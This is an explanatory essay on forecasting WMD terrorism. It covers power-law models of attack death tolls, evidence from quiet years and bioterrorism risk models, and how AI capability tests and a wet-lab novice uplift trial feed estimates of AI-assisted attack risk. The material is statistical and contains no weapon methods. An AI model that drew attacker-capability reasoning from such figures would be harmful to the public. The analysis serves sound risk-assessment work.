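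New surveys could avoid several of these problems. Almost every Lugar respondent answered almost every question, on topics from uranium smuggling to germ weapons, and Baxter and colleagues conclude that many of the answers were not expert ones. They would put each question only to people who know the subject and ask for a range as well as a single figure. A survey should also ask separately about attacks that kill at least one, ten, a hundred and a thousand people. The smaller attacks happen often enough that researchers could tell within a few years which respondents are well calibrated. No survey has tested whether skill at predicting attacks that kill ten people carries over to attacks that kill a hundred thousand.

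## When rare, very large attacks carry most of the expected harm

In its March 2021 defence review, the British government judged it likely that a terrorist group would launch a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 2030. The science writer Tom Chivers pointed out in UnHerd (2021) that a nuclear bomb in London would fulfil this forecast, but so would a repeat of the Tokyo subway attack, which killed 13 people. The forecast doesn't specify how many deaths to expect. Years without such an attack can be good evidence about the chance of one yet very poor evidence about the expected number of deaths.

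Suppose there is a 0.2% chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected harm is 0.002 × 1,000,000 = 2,000 deaths a year. Yet the chance of 22 years without such an attack is 0.998^22, or 96%, so those years would be almost no evidence against the 0.2% estimate.

A smaller kind of attack that kills 1,000 people and has a 5% chance of happening each year would add only 50 expected deaths a year. The chance of 22 years without one is about 32%, so a quiet record is stronger evidence against this estimate than against the one for the larger attack. With a = 1, the discount factor for quiet years is 0.48 for the smaller attack and 0.96 for the larger.

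| | Original estimate | After 22 quiet years, rates unrelated | After 22 quiet years, rates linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an attack | 5.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,050 | 1,940 | 960 |

If the rates of small and large attacks are unrelated, the quiet years halve the estimated chance of an attack but lower expected deaths by only 5%. In the last column, the rates rise and fall together, for example because the same few groups would carry out both kinds of attack. The absence of small attacks is then evidence that large ones are less likely too, and expected deaths fall by more than half. A quiet record is therefore more reassuring about the worst attacks when their rate is closely tied to that of smaller ones.

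### How a power law works

One way to relate them is to fit a single curve to attacks of all sizes. In a power law, the share of attacks that kill at least x people is

(x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

where x_min is the death toll at which the pattern begins and α (the Greek letter alpha) is the exponent. With α = 2.4, attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are 10^1.4, or about 25, times rarer.

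In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) show how odd such a distribution is by imagining that Americans' heights followed one. If the average height stayed about the same, some 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

The power-law exponent determines how much very large attacks contribute to expected deaths. At 2.4, attacks that kill ten times as many people are 25 times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size adds less to expected deaths than the one before. At 1.5, they are only about three times rarer, so each step adds more than the last. The dividing line is an exponent of 2, at or below which the average death toll is infinite unless something limits the size of an attack.

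When losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large events make up most of the total, the average over a short record usually understates the true average. In the example of the million-death attack, the true average is 2,000 deaths a year, but 96% of all possible 22-year records average zero and the other 4% average at least 45,000.

### Terrorist attacks since 1968

Clauset and colleagues used a database from the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism, which by June 2006 held more than 28,000 attacks in 187 countries. They kept the 10,878 that had killed or injured somebody. They then fitted a power law to the death counts, starting at 12 deaths because that threshold gave the best fit. The exponent that made the 547 attacks above the threshold most probable was 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06. A standard test, based on the largest gap between the curve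 and the data, did not reject the fit.

Researchers concluded that the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, with 2,749 deaths in their data, was not a statistical outlier, because the curve that describes attacks with a dozen deaths also allows for one that large. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) compares this reasoning with the study of earthquakes, where seismologists use small tremors to help estimate how often large ones will come.

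Seismologists know that the same physical process produces small and large earthquakes. Nobody has settled why terrorist death tolls follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues suggest that longer planning makes an attack deadlier but also gives the police more time to stop it. If the death toll grows exponentially with planning time and the chance of getting that far shrinks exponentially, death tolls will follow a power law. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes a rival account in which terrorist cells merge and break up until their sizes follow a power law, and assumes that an attack's death toll tracks the size of the cell.

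The exponent also varies with the weapon. Counting deaths and injuries together, it was 2.5 for explosives, 1.9 for fire and 1.5 for chemical and biological weapons. The last figure is based on only 19 attacks, and one of them, the release of sarin in Tokyo, accounts for 5,012 of about 5,200 casualties. Clauset and colleagues acknowledge that this count is too high. The average chemical or biological attack in the data had 274 casualties, or about 11 if Tokyo is excluded. An analyst who calculated the average in early 1995, before the Tokyo attack, would have been badly misled, but the later average depends heavily on that single event.

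### The odds of another 11 September

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used the curve to estimate the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths. They began with 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the attack on New York so that it would not influence the estimate. They then drew a random sample of the same size from the rest, allowing repeats, fitted a curve to it and calculated the chance. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

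A short calculation comes close to their result. The data include 994 attacks with at least ten deaths. With α = 2.4, the chance that any one of them kills 2,749 or more is 274.9^−1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. Over 994 attacks, the chance of at least one that deadly is 32%.

Clauset and Woodard also tried two curves whose tails eventually thin out faster than a power law's, the stretched exponential and the log-normal. Clauset and colleagues had rejected the log-normal in 2007, but Clauset and Woodard could not tell the three curves apart using data on attacks with at least ten deaths. They therefore gave a range of 11% to 35% for the 40 years. For 2012 to 2021, they made separate forecasts for three possible numbers of deadly attacks per year.

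| Curve | 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, 400 attacks a year | 2012–2021, 2,000 a year | 2012–2021, 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The historical power-law figure rises to 35% if the method also estimates where the tail begins. On the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, the figure is 53%, with a 90% confidence interval from 12% to 85%.

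The *Annals of Applied Statistics* chose the paper for debate at a 2013 conference (Paddock 2013) and printed several comments under the title *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Gill (2013) objected to treating 40 years of attacks as independent draws from one unchanging distribution, since home-grown terrorism had declined sharply in Western Europe and had been almost absent from Eastern Europe before the Soviet collapse. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the true probability of a catastrophe. In four of six set-ups, the 90% confidence intervals contained that probability about 90% of the time, but in the other two they did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

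White (2013) used American presidents to show how poorly history can predict rare human acts. A forecaster in 1864 who relied on the historical record would have expected no presidential assassinations in the next 40 years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902 would have expected five in the twentieth century, but only one more followed.

To score the forecast for 2012 to 2021, we need to decide which column applies. According to Gill, the Global Terrorism Database listed just over 104,000 attacks up to 2011, and the total had passed 200,000 by the end of 2019. That is roughly 12,000 a year, of which about 4,700 were deadly if the deadly share stayed at its earlier 39%. This database had included nearly three times as many deadly attacks as the one Clauset and Woodard used, so the figure must be scaled down for comparison, and the column for 2,000 a year is probably the fairest.

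No attack in those ten years killed 2,749 people, so the Brier scores in that column are 0.21 for the power law, 0.09 for the stretched exponential and 0.04 for the log-normal. This result favours the log-normal over the power law by only 1.5 to 1. Scores across the whole table range from 0.002 to 0.89, so almost no outcome could have contradicted the full forecast, which can be tested only after someone has counted the attacks.

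Even the outcome depends on what counts as one attack. In August 2014 Islamic State massacred Yazidis around Sinjar in northern Iraq and may have killed more than 2,749 people, but the killings took place over several days and in many villages. The database behind the forecast treats an attack on one target, in one city, on one day as a single event. If the whole massacre were counted as one attack, the evidence would favour the power law instead, by 2.4 to 1.

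### From bombs to pathogens

Clauset and Woodard also broke down the historical estimate by weapon. For chemical and biological attacks, the chance of at least one with 2,749 or more deaths between 1968 and 2007 was 2.3%, compared with 37% for explosives. The curve for chemical and biological weapons has the heavier tail, but such attacks were so rare at every size that this barely raised the estimate. A 2.3% chance in 40 years is about 0.06% a year, and at that rate there is a 99% chance of going 22 years without an attack that large.

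Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended the same curve to much larger attacks in one of three rough models of the risk of human extinction from biological weapons. They call this model a "naive power law extrapolation". They assume one attack a year, each killing at least one person. With α = 1.5, the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is (5 billion)^−0.5, or 0.000014. They also assume that one in ten attacks of that size would eventually lead to extinction, which gives a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

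The curve measures casualties, most of them people injured in Tokyo, while the extrapolation is for deaths. The difference is large because very few of the people injured in Tokyo died. The Tokyo attack also used a chemical, sarin, which does not spread from person to person.

The starting rate is also too high. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, or about two every three years. In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own list of 42 incidents over 42 years, only the anthrax letters killed anyone.

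| Size of attack | Number the model implies in 42 years | Number on the list |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 death | 42 | 1 |
| At least 100 deaths | 4.2 | 0 |
| At least 1,000 deaths | 1.3 | 0 |

The model implies a 26% chance of no thousand-death attacks, so their absence is unremarkable. It implies only a 1.5% chance of no hundred-death attacks, and the shortage of attacks with any deaths rules out the model's starting rate of deadly attacks altogether. Lowering that rate to one deadly attack in 42 years, without changing the rest of the model, cuts the extinction risk to about 3 in 100 million.

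With such a curve, an uneventful record is evidence against catastrophes too rare to expect in that time, and most of that evidence comes from the absence of small attacks. This inference works only if the curve holds, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that their historical data leave out what they regard as the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced weapons easier to build. They offer the model as an order-of-magnitude guess.

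### Where the curve might end

A curve fitted mostly to attacks with bombs and guns may not describe nuclear attacks. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the power law with α = 2.4 implies an attack with half a million deaths about once in 23,000 years, while Allison's first forecast implied a nuclear attack about once in 14 years. This gap does not show that Allison was wrong, because a group that got a nuclear bomb would go from killing dozens of people to killing hundreds of thousands in one step, and the record of car bombs does not indicate how likely a group is to get a nuclear bomb. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that the lack of tested models of how attacks come about is a particular problem for nuclear weapons.

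Chivers extended the 2007 curve by holding a pencil against his screen, and got one attack with 10,000 or more victims about every 370 years. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the formula gives one about every 96 years. Much of the difference is because he assumed about 270 attacks a year. He warned that power laws become less and less useful for prediction at the top end.

The tail could also end at some maximum death toll. In the planning model of Clauset and colleagues, the possible death toll grows only up to a limit, perhaps set by the weapon, the target or the group's resources. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* argues that a sophisticated biological weapon requires much more than materials and instructions, including practical knowledge that people gain only through experience. Even specialists can find it hard to repeat a published experiment. Terrorists may therefore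 prefer simpler methods, which would keep most attacks small.

The next table gives the expected deaths per attack if no attack can kill more than the stated number. This limit greatly changes the result for one exponent but hardly affects the other.

| Most people an attack can kill | α = 2.4, attacks with at least 10 deaths | α = 1.5, attacks with at least 1 death |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.4 | 199 |
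| 1 million | 34.8 | 1,999 |
| 5 billion | 35.0 | 141,420 |

Raising the limit from 10,000 deaths to 5 billion barely changes the average for bombs and guns, but it raises the average for the biological curve 700-fold. Years without a very large attack can't help us choose between the three rows, because all three imply the same number of attacks that kill a thousand or more people. At one deadly attack a year, each row gives a 50% chance of going 22 years without an attack that large.

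Only someone very confident in a limit on deaths can ignore attacks that would exceed it. If someone accepts the biological curve, is 90% sure that no group could kill more than 10,000 people, and otherwise puts the limit at a million, they should expect 0.9 × 199 + 0.1 × 1,999 = 379 deaths per attack. More than half of those expected deaths come from the 10% chance that the limit is a million.

Still, 19 attacks and one outsized injury count are a weak basis for an exponent of 1.5. Contagion is the better argument for a heavy tail in biological attacks. A bomber who wants to kill ten times as many people generally needs a bigger bomb or a more crowded target, but a disease that spreads can keep killing without further effort from the attacker. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed more than 50 million people. This argument does not apply to agents that aren't contagious, such as anthrax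 and ricin, and it cannot be used to estimate how often anyone would succeed in starting an epidemic.

### Forecasts and exposure

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme risks, argues that scoring yes-or-no forecasts is the wrong exercise when losses are heavy-tailed. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) and a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) both describe a trader who predicts that the market will go up but bets on it going down, because a fall is less likely but could be very large. If the market has a 70% chance of rising 1% and a 30% chance of falling 10%, "up" is the right prediction, but the expected change is a loss of 2.3%.

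In Taleb's terms, calibration tests only whether a forecaster gets the probability of an event right, while a person's exposure depends on the whole range of possible losses. Two terrorism forecasters may both put the yearly chance of an attack with at least a thousand deaths at 1%, but one may expect such an attack to kill 2,000 people and the other 2 million. They will get identical Brier scores whether or not such an attack occurs, even though their estimates of the harm differ by a factor of 1,000.

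The probability of an attack still matters, even though Taleb is right that we learn little about exposure from a good score on such a question. Expected deaths equal the probability of an attack times the average number of deaths if one occurs, so a forecaster who overstates the probability tenfold also overstates expected deaths tenfold. Yes-or-no questions can also measure exposure if there are enough of them, because the chances of at least one death, at least two deaths and so on add up to the expected number of deaths. A forecaster could answer for a handful of thresholds and estimate the rest from those.

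The highest thresholds may contribute most of the expected deaths, and nobody can check forecasts for those thresholds within a lifetime. With α = 1.5 and a limit of a million deaths, thresholds above 10,000 account for 90% of the total. A forecaster could therefore be well calibrated on every question anyone has been able to score and still be wrong about nearly all of the expected harm.

### "51 percent or 15 percent"

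Allison relies on a related argument when he remarks that the choice between 51% and 15% is not the central point. He writes that "threat equals likelihood times consequences", but his argument also depends heavily on the premise that prevention is cheap. Suppose a nuclear attack would kill half a million people, as Allison estimates for a bomb in Times Square, and a prevention programme would remove a tenth of the risk over ten years.

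| Chance of an attack in ten years | Expected deaths | Cost per death prevented, $10 billion programme | Cost per death prevented, $100 billion programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 255,000 | $0.4 million | $3.9 million |
| 15% | 75,000 | $1.3 million | $13 million |
| 1% | 5,000 | $20 million | $200 million |

US agencies commonly accept costs of around $10 million per life saved. By that standard, the cheaper programme is worth funding at either of Allison's figures, so he is right that the choice between those figures doesn't matter when costs are modest, but it does matter for the larger programme. At 1%, where some sceptics would put the odds, even the cheaper programme looks expensive if only deaths count. Counting the economic and political damage of a nuclear attack would strengthen the case for both programmes.

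Without a limit on cost, an argument based on the scale of the consequences can justify almost any expense. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 years of human life, because it would prevent all future generations from existing. In their power-law model, spending $250 billion to reduce the risk by 1% costs between $18 and $50 per year of life saved. If the risk of extinction were a thousand times smaller, the cost would still be at most $50,000 per year, below the $100,000 that they treat as reasonable in health care, so evidence about the probability would barely affect the conclusion.

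Their result depends heavily on counting those future generations. When they discount future benefits by 1% to 5% a year, the same model gives a cost between $110,000 and $500,000 per year of life, and they concede that basic health care would then be a better purchase. Knowing the stakes also isn't enough to rank possible catastrophes. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war could both kill enormous numbers of people, so dividing a budget between them requires some idea of which is more likely.

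Millett and Snyder-Beattie reply to sceptics that uncertainty is no reason for comfort, because doubt about an extremely low estimate tends to raise the expected risk. For example, if an analyst puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a million but sees a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in a thousand, the weighted average is about 11 in a million. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a tiny estimate as settled, but it doesn't support a high estimate such as Allison's, where most of the room for error lies below the stated figure.

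The size of the possible loss does not justify a probability that is too high. Expected harm already accounts for the deaths by multiplying them by the probability, so a forecaster who also raises the probability because the attack would be so terrible counts them twice.

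## How AI capability tests are turned into estimates of attack risk

Some analysts now try to estimate how likely an AI-assisted attack is and how many people it would kill. They start from capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or help a person do. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, for example by asking it hard questions about virology. The chance of an attack also depends on how many people want to make a weapon and what else would stop them, so it can't be read from a high score alone.

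*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, is the fullest public attempt to turn capability test results into an estimate of attack risk. It covers a single scenario, in which one person or a group of up to five, acting without orders from a state or a terrorist organisation, builds a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. This would exclude Aum Shinrikyo, since more than five of its members worked on weapons, and any anthrax attack, because anthrax isn't contagious. The estimate therefore covers only part of the total risk from biological weapons.

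### Six numbers

Righetti's model multiplies six numbers. It begins with the number of people who have enough money to make an attempt, divided into three groups: about 150,000 with a PhD in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and 200 million others. Righetti scaled up American statistics on degrees and wealth to the whole world to get these figures, so they are among the best-supported in the model.

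He then estimates that 20% of the PhDs, 1% of the STEM graduates and 0.1% of the others could make a known virus in a laboratory if nobody interfered. When he wrote, he knew of no public study that had measured how well non-experts do this kind of work. He relied mainly on the judgement of experts, whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

These percentages depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates from records of past plots and a survey that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles. Of those who put in one month, 32% would still be trying after three months and 8% after a year. He looked at how long people stick to diets and gym memberships as a rough check. Survey respondents expected most successes among STEM graduates to come from the few who kept going for at least six months. An AI system would therefore have to help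 novices a great deal in the first few months to make a large difference.

People who can do the laboratory work may still fail to get materials or attract police attention. Righetti estimates that 67% of the capable PhDs and 33% of the other capable people would overcome these obstacles. His summary table labels these figures as the shares who would be caught or stopped, but his calculations use them as the shares who succeed.

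This estimate draws heavily on the history of terrorism and crime. In one database of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, individuals who sought a biological agent got one in 10 of 48 cases (21%). Righetti also considered 32 plots to assassinate American presidents, only two of which injured or killed the target, and 23 major heists, only five of which failed. He chose figures above 21% because anyone able to succeed in the laboratory is probably more competent than the average plotter.

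The number of people who would try is the hardest to estimate. Righetti estimates that each year 0.3 per million PhDs, 0.03 per million STEM graduates and 0.01 per million others would spend at least a month trying. He judged that about two STEM graduates in 30 years had sought biological agents and might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one, which works out at 0.01 per million a year. Known plots against American presidents are about ten times as frequent. Some of the forecasters he surveyed gave rates far higher still, which he found unreasonable.

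Multiplying these rates by the size of each group gives an estimate of between two and three people worldwide each year who would spend at least a month on such a project. The few terrorists publicly known to have sought biological weapons for mass murder concentrated on agents that don't cause epidemics, so this estimate may seem high, but public records miss some attempts. For example, the United States has had about eight publicly known ricin incidents this century, but some experts told Righetti they believed the true number was more than ten a year.

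Righetti estimates that a released virus has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic. He multiplied a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads, then rounded the result up from 16%. Terrorists have never successfully used a contagious pathogen, so the estimate can't come from their record. He based it largely on private conversations with experts, and withholds some of the detail because it is sensitive.

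He uses a death toll of 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million, based on natural epidemics since 1600. Epidemic death tolls are heavy-tailed, so the average depends on how he treats the largest epidemics. Most of the averages he considered lie between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers them to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

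### Adding AI and multiplying through

Righetti then supposes that AI passes two capability thresholds. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of STEM graduates to make a virus within three months. In the second, AI helps STEM graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. Both results are hypothetical, and the estimates assume that nobody has added safeguards in response.

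| Factor | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Education and wealth statistics |
| Could make a virus | 20%; 40% with AI | 1%; 11% with AI | 0.1%; 1% with AI | Expert judgement; the 11% is a hypothetical AI test result |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% | History of terrorism and crime, adjusted upwards |
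| Would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03; 0.06 with AI | 0.01; 0.02 with AI | History of terrorism and other violence, plus judgement |
| Attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Expert judgement |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | History of natural epidemics |

Multiplying the first four rows gives the yearly chance that someone in each group releases a working virus. Multiplying the total by 20% gives the yearly chance of an epidemic.

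| | Without AI help | With AI past both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Release by a biology PhD | 0.60% | 1.2% |
| Release by a STEM graduate | 0.20% | 4.4% |
| Release by anyone else | 0.07% | 1.3% |
| Any release | 0.87% | 6.9% |
| Epidemic | 0.17% | 1.4% |

Righetti's headline figures are 0.15% a year without AI help and 1.0% with it. In his more detailed tables, 26% of capable people without a PhD overcome the practical obstacles, instead of 33%, which lowers the products of the inputs to 0.16% and 1.1%. The headline figures therefore follow from the inputs, allowing for rounding and for his use of simulations instead of multiplying single numbers.

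The simulations produce wide 90% ranges, 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it, and the headline figures are the middle values. Someone who needs a single probability should use the average instead, as in the earlier example with three rates for nuclear terrorism. If the results are roughly log-normal, as Righetti assumes for many of the inputs, the averages are about 0.35% and 2.6%, more than twice the headline figures.

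Righetti's estimates of deaths also differ from the product of his point estimates. He gives 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it, while multiplying the point estimates gives about 4,300 and 34,000. He values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year. He also considers a third threshold, at which AI helps to find more dangerous viruses, and puts the yearly risk at 1.3% and the deaths at about 52,000.

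The estimate of the risk without AI help uses no results from AI tests. In the AI scenario, a test would directly measure only the rise in STEM graduates' success rate from 1% to 11%. That change alone raises the risk from 0.17% to 0.57%. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the success rate of PhDs and multiply the third group's by ten, and that better odds would tempt twice as many people without a PhD to try. These guesses are reasonable, but they account for about two thirds of the increase in risk. The threshold for attack plans doesn't change any number in the table, because he expects the lower ability of the people AI newly makes capable to roughly cancel out its help with planning.

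Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. One of the experts, Gary Ackerman, had earlier run his own survey on unconventional terrorism. The reviewers' median estimate was 0.1% a year without AI help (90% range 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with it (0.1% to 3.3%). GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the web page that presents the report, gives 0.1% and 0.6% as Righetti's own conclusion, but in the report they are the reviewers' figures.

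The agreement between Righetti and his reviewers is weaker evidence for his estimates than it looks. The reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning before they answered, so his numbers may have influenced theirs, as he acknowledges. They also disagreed sharply with each other, which the medians don't show. On several inputs, some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

### What a larger panel expected

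*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) is a larger survey, conducted for the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for their forecasts without showing them Righetti's numbers. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about solving laboratory problems.

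"Human-caused" covers accidents, such as laboratory leaks, as well as attacks. It also covers governments and large groups, which Righetti leaves out. The threshold of 100,000 deaths is ten times his. The 0.3% and his 0.15% are therefore estimates of different things, and their closeness does little to confirm either.

The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. This is slightly lower than the 1.5% for a high score on the written test, even though someone who has made a virus is much closer to an attack than someone with access to a model that does well in exams. The experts may have taken the high score as a sign that AI would help trained scientists too. Or they may have found it hard to keep such small probabilities consistent across many questions.

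The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the survey, their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from getting around their models' refusals and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. That drop is about 90% of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. The estimate depends on the measures working as intended and, like the survey's other figures, is a judgement, since nobody has observed a human-caused epidemic with and without these measures.

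Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already done so by April 2025. On a literal reading, this met the condition, and the median expert's forecast should have risen to 1.5%.

There is a case for taking the experts' forecast less literally. An expert who expected the result in the 2030s probably imagined an AI system that would also be better than o3 at everything else that matters for an attack. o3's result shows that AI was advancing faster than the experts thought, but also that passing the test was less of a milestone than they had assumed. After o3 passed, the institute surveyed another panel, which again gave a median of 0.3%. Its membership was partly different, so this is only a hint that experts no longer expected passing the test to raise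 the risk fivefold.

### A trial in a real laboratory

A written test can't show whether a novice with an AI system would succeed at a laboratory bench. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more successful a person is at a task with AI help than with only other tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured uplift in the summer of 2025. Righetti is a senior author, so the trial is not fully independent of his model.

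The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks that represent steps in building a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the staff who judged their results did not know which group each participant was in.

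The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. AI users were somewhat more successful at growing cells, and a higher proportion of them reached each of the 22 intermediate steps except one. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, but the 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62.

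So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and calculate that at the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is still informative about very large effects. A standard calculation puts the difference between the groups somewhere between 10 percentage points in favour of the internet and 7 in favour of AI, which excludes the 10-point gain in Righetti's threshold. The comparison is approximate because his threshold involves a complete procedure over three months, while the trial split the work into separate and partly simplified tasks.

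With the trial's result, Righetti's model can use a measured uplift instead of a hypothetical one. If AI multiplies the success of everyone without a PhD by 1.4 and changes nothing else, the yearly risk of an epidemic rises from 0.17% to 0.20%. The ends of the 95% range for that multiplier give 0.16% and 0.26%. All three estimates are far below the 1.4% that the same calculation gives for AI past both thresholds. They apply to mid-2025 models used by novices who had four hours of training with them, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

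This was partly because AI gave the novices bad advice that they could not recognise as bad. In one task, models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Novices benefit much more from AI when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A developer that ran only this kind of test could easily overestimate what the same people would achieve in a laboratory.

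### How forecasters took the result

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, predicting 8% and 16%.

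Experts in the institute's first survey underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, and forecasters in the second overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. These errors have opposite effects on a risk estimate, so someone who corrects only the first, by noting that AI passed the test years earlier than they expected, will end up with too high an estimate.

After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Almost half did not change their forecast, and nine raised it. A small change is reasonable if most of the risk they had in mind came from accidents, governments or trained scientists, because a trial with novices provides little evidence about those risks.

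The forecasters also considered a similar trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median forecast of an outbreak would be 0.7%. They therefore expected a fivefold uplift to roughly double the risk. They did not think this result was likely. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The same forecasters had overestimated the results of the first trial, so they may have overcorrected.

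### Trained scientists

Developers report results from their own tests in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. Some of these tests involve scientists instead of novices. In one from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhD-level training wrote plans. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but no plan was judged fully workable. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.5 includes a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, on which the earlier GPT-5.3 Codex scored about 44%, compared with 54% for experts.

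These findings bear on biology PhDs, who account for about 70% of the risk without AI help in Righetti's model. They are fewer than one in a thousand of the people he counts, but he considers them more capable and more likely to try. If AI doubled their success rate in the laboratory and did nothing for anyone else, the yearly risk would rise from 0.17% to 0.29%. The highest uplift for novices that is consistent with the trial by Hong and colleagues would raise it only to 0.26%. However, the doubling is Righetti's guess. Anthropic's test can't confirm it because the test assessed only written plans, and computer-based tests did not predict how well novices would do in the laboratory.

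## How much the record should lower AI risk estimates

The failed forecasts of WMD terrorism came from expert judgement, as do many of the inputs to AI risk estimates, so sceptics cite those forecasts as a reason to lower the estimates. They may be making any of three arguments: that decades without a catastrophic attack point to a low yearly rate, that experts on these weapons have overestimated the danger before, or that earlier warnings misjudged what keeps terrorists from carrying out such attacks. These arguments support lowering different estimates by different amounts.

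### Quiet years

With 22 quiet years and a = 1, the discount factor D cuts a high estimate by more than half but hardly changes a low one.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | D | Rate after the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear forecast like Allison's in 2004 | 7% | 0.39 | 2.8% |
| Median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, before any AI advance | 0.3% | 0.94 | 0.28% |
| Righetti, without AI help | 0.15% | 0.97 | 0.145% |

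The two recent estimates shouldn't be lowered even this much, because the people who made them already knew that no terrorist had ever started an epidemic. Righetti also set the yearly rate of attempts partly by counting people who had sought biological agents between 1993 and 2024, so multiplying his 0.15% by 0.97 would count those years twice.

Experts can know the record without using it in their estimates. Allison knew in 2018 that a decade had passed without a nuclear attack, but he left it out of his list of reasons to lower the odds. Nobody can tell how much weight each expert in the 2025 survey gave to the quiet years. For an estimate of 0.3%, this hardly matters, because applying D by mistake changes the estimate by only 0.02 percentage points.

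Double counting distorts the estimates for AI-assisted attacks more. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.5% if AI could match a team of virologists on a written test. Applying 22 years without an attack to that figure gives a D of 0.75 and lowers it to 1.1%. But no such AI existed for nearly all of those years, so the absence of an attack during them is no evidence about the risk once it exists.

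OpenAI's o3 model met the experts' condition in April 2025, when it outscored 94% of expert virologists, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026). Eighteen months have passed since then, which gives a D of 0.98. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would lower D only to 0.94. Halving an estimate of 1.5% a year would take 67 years without a catastrophic attack.

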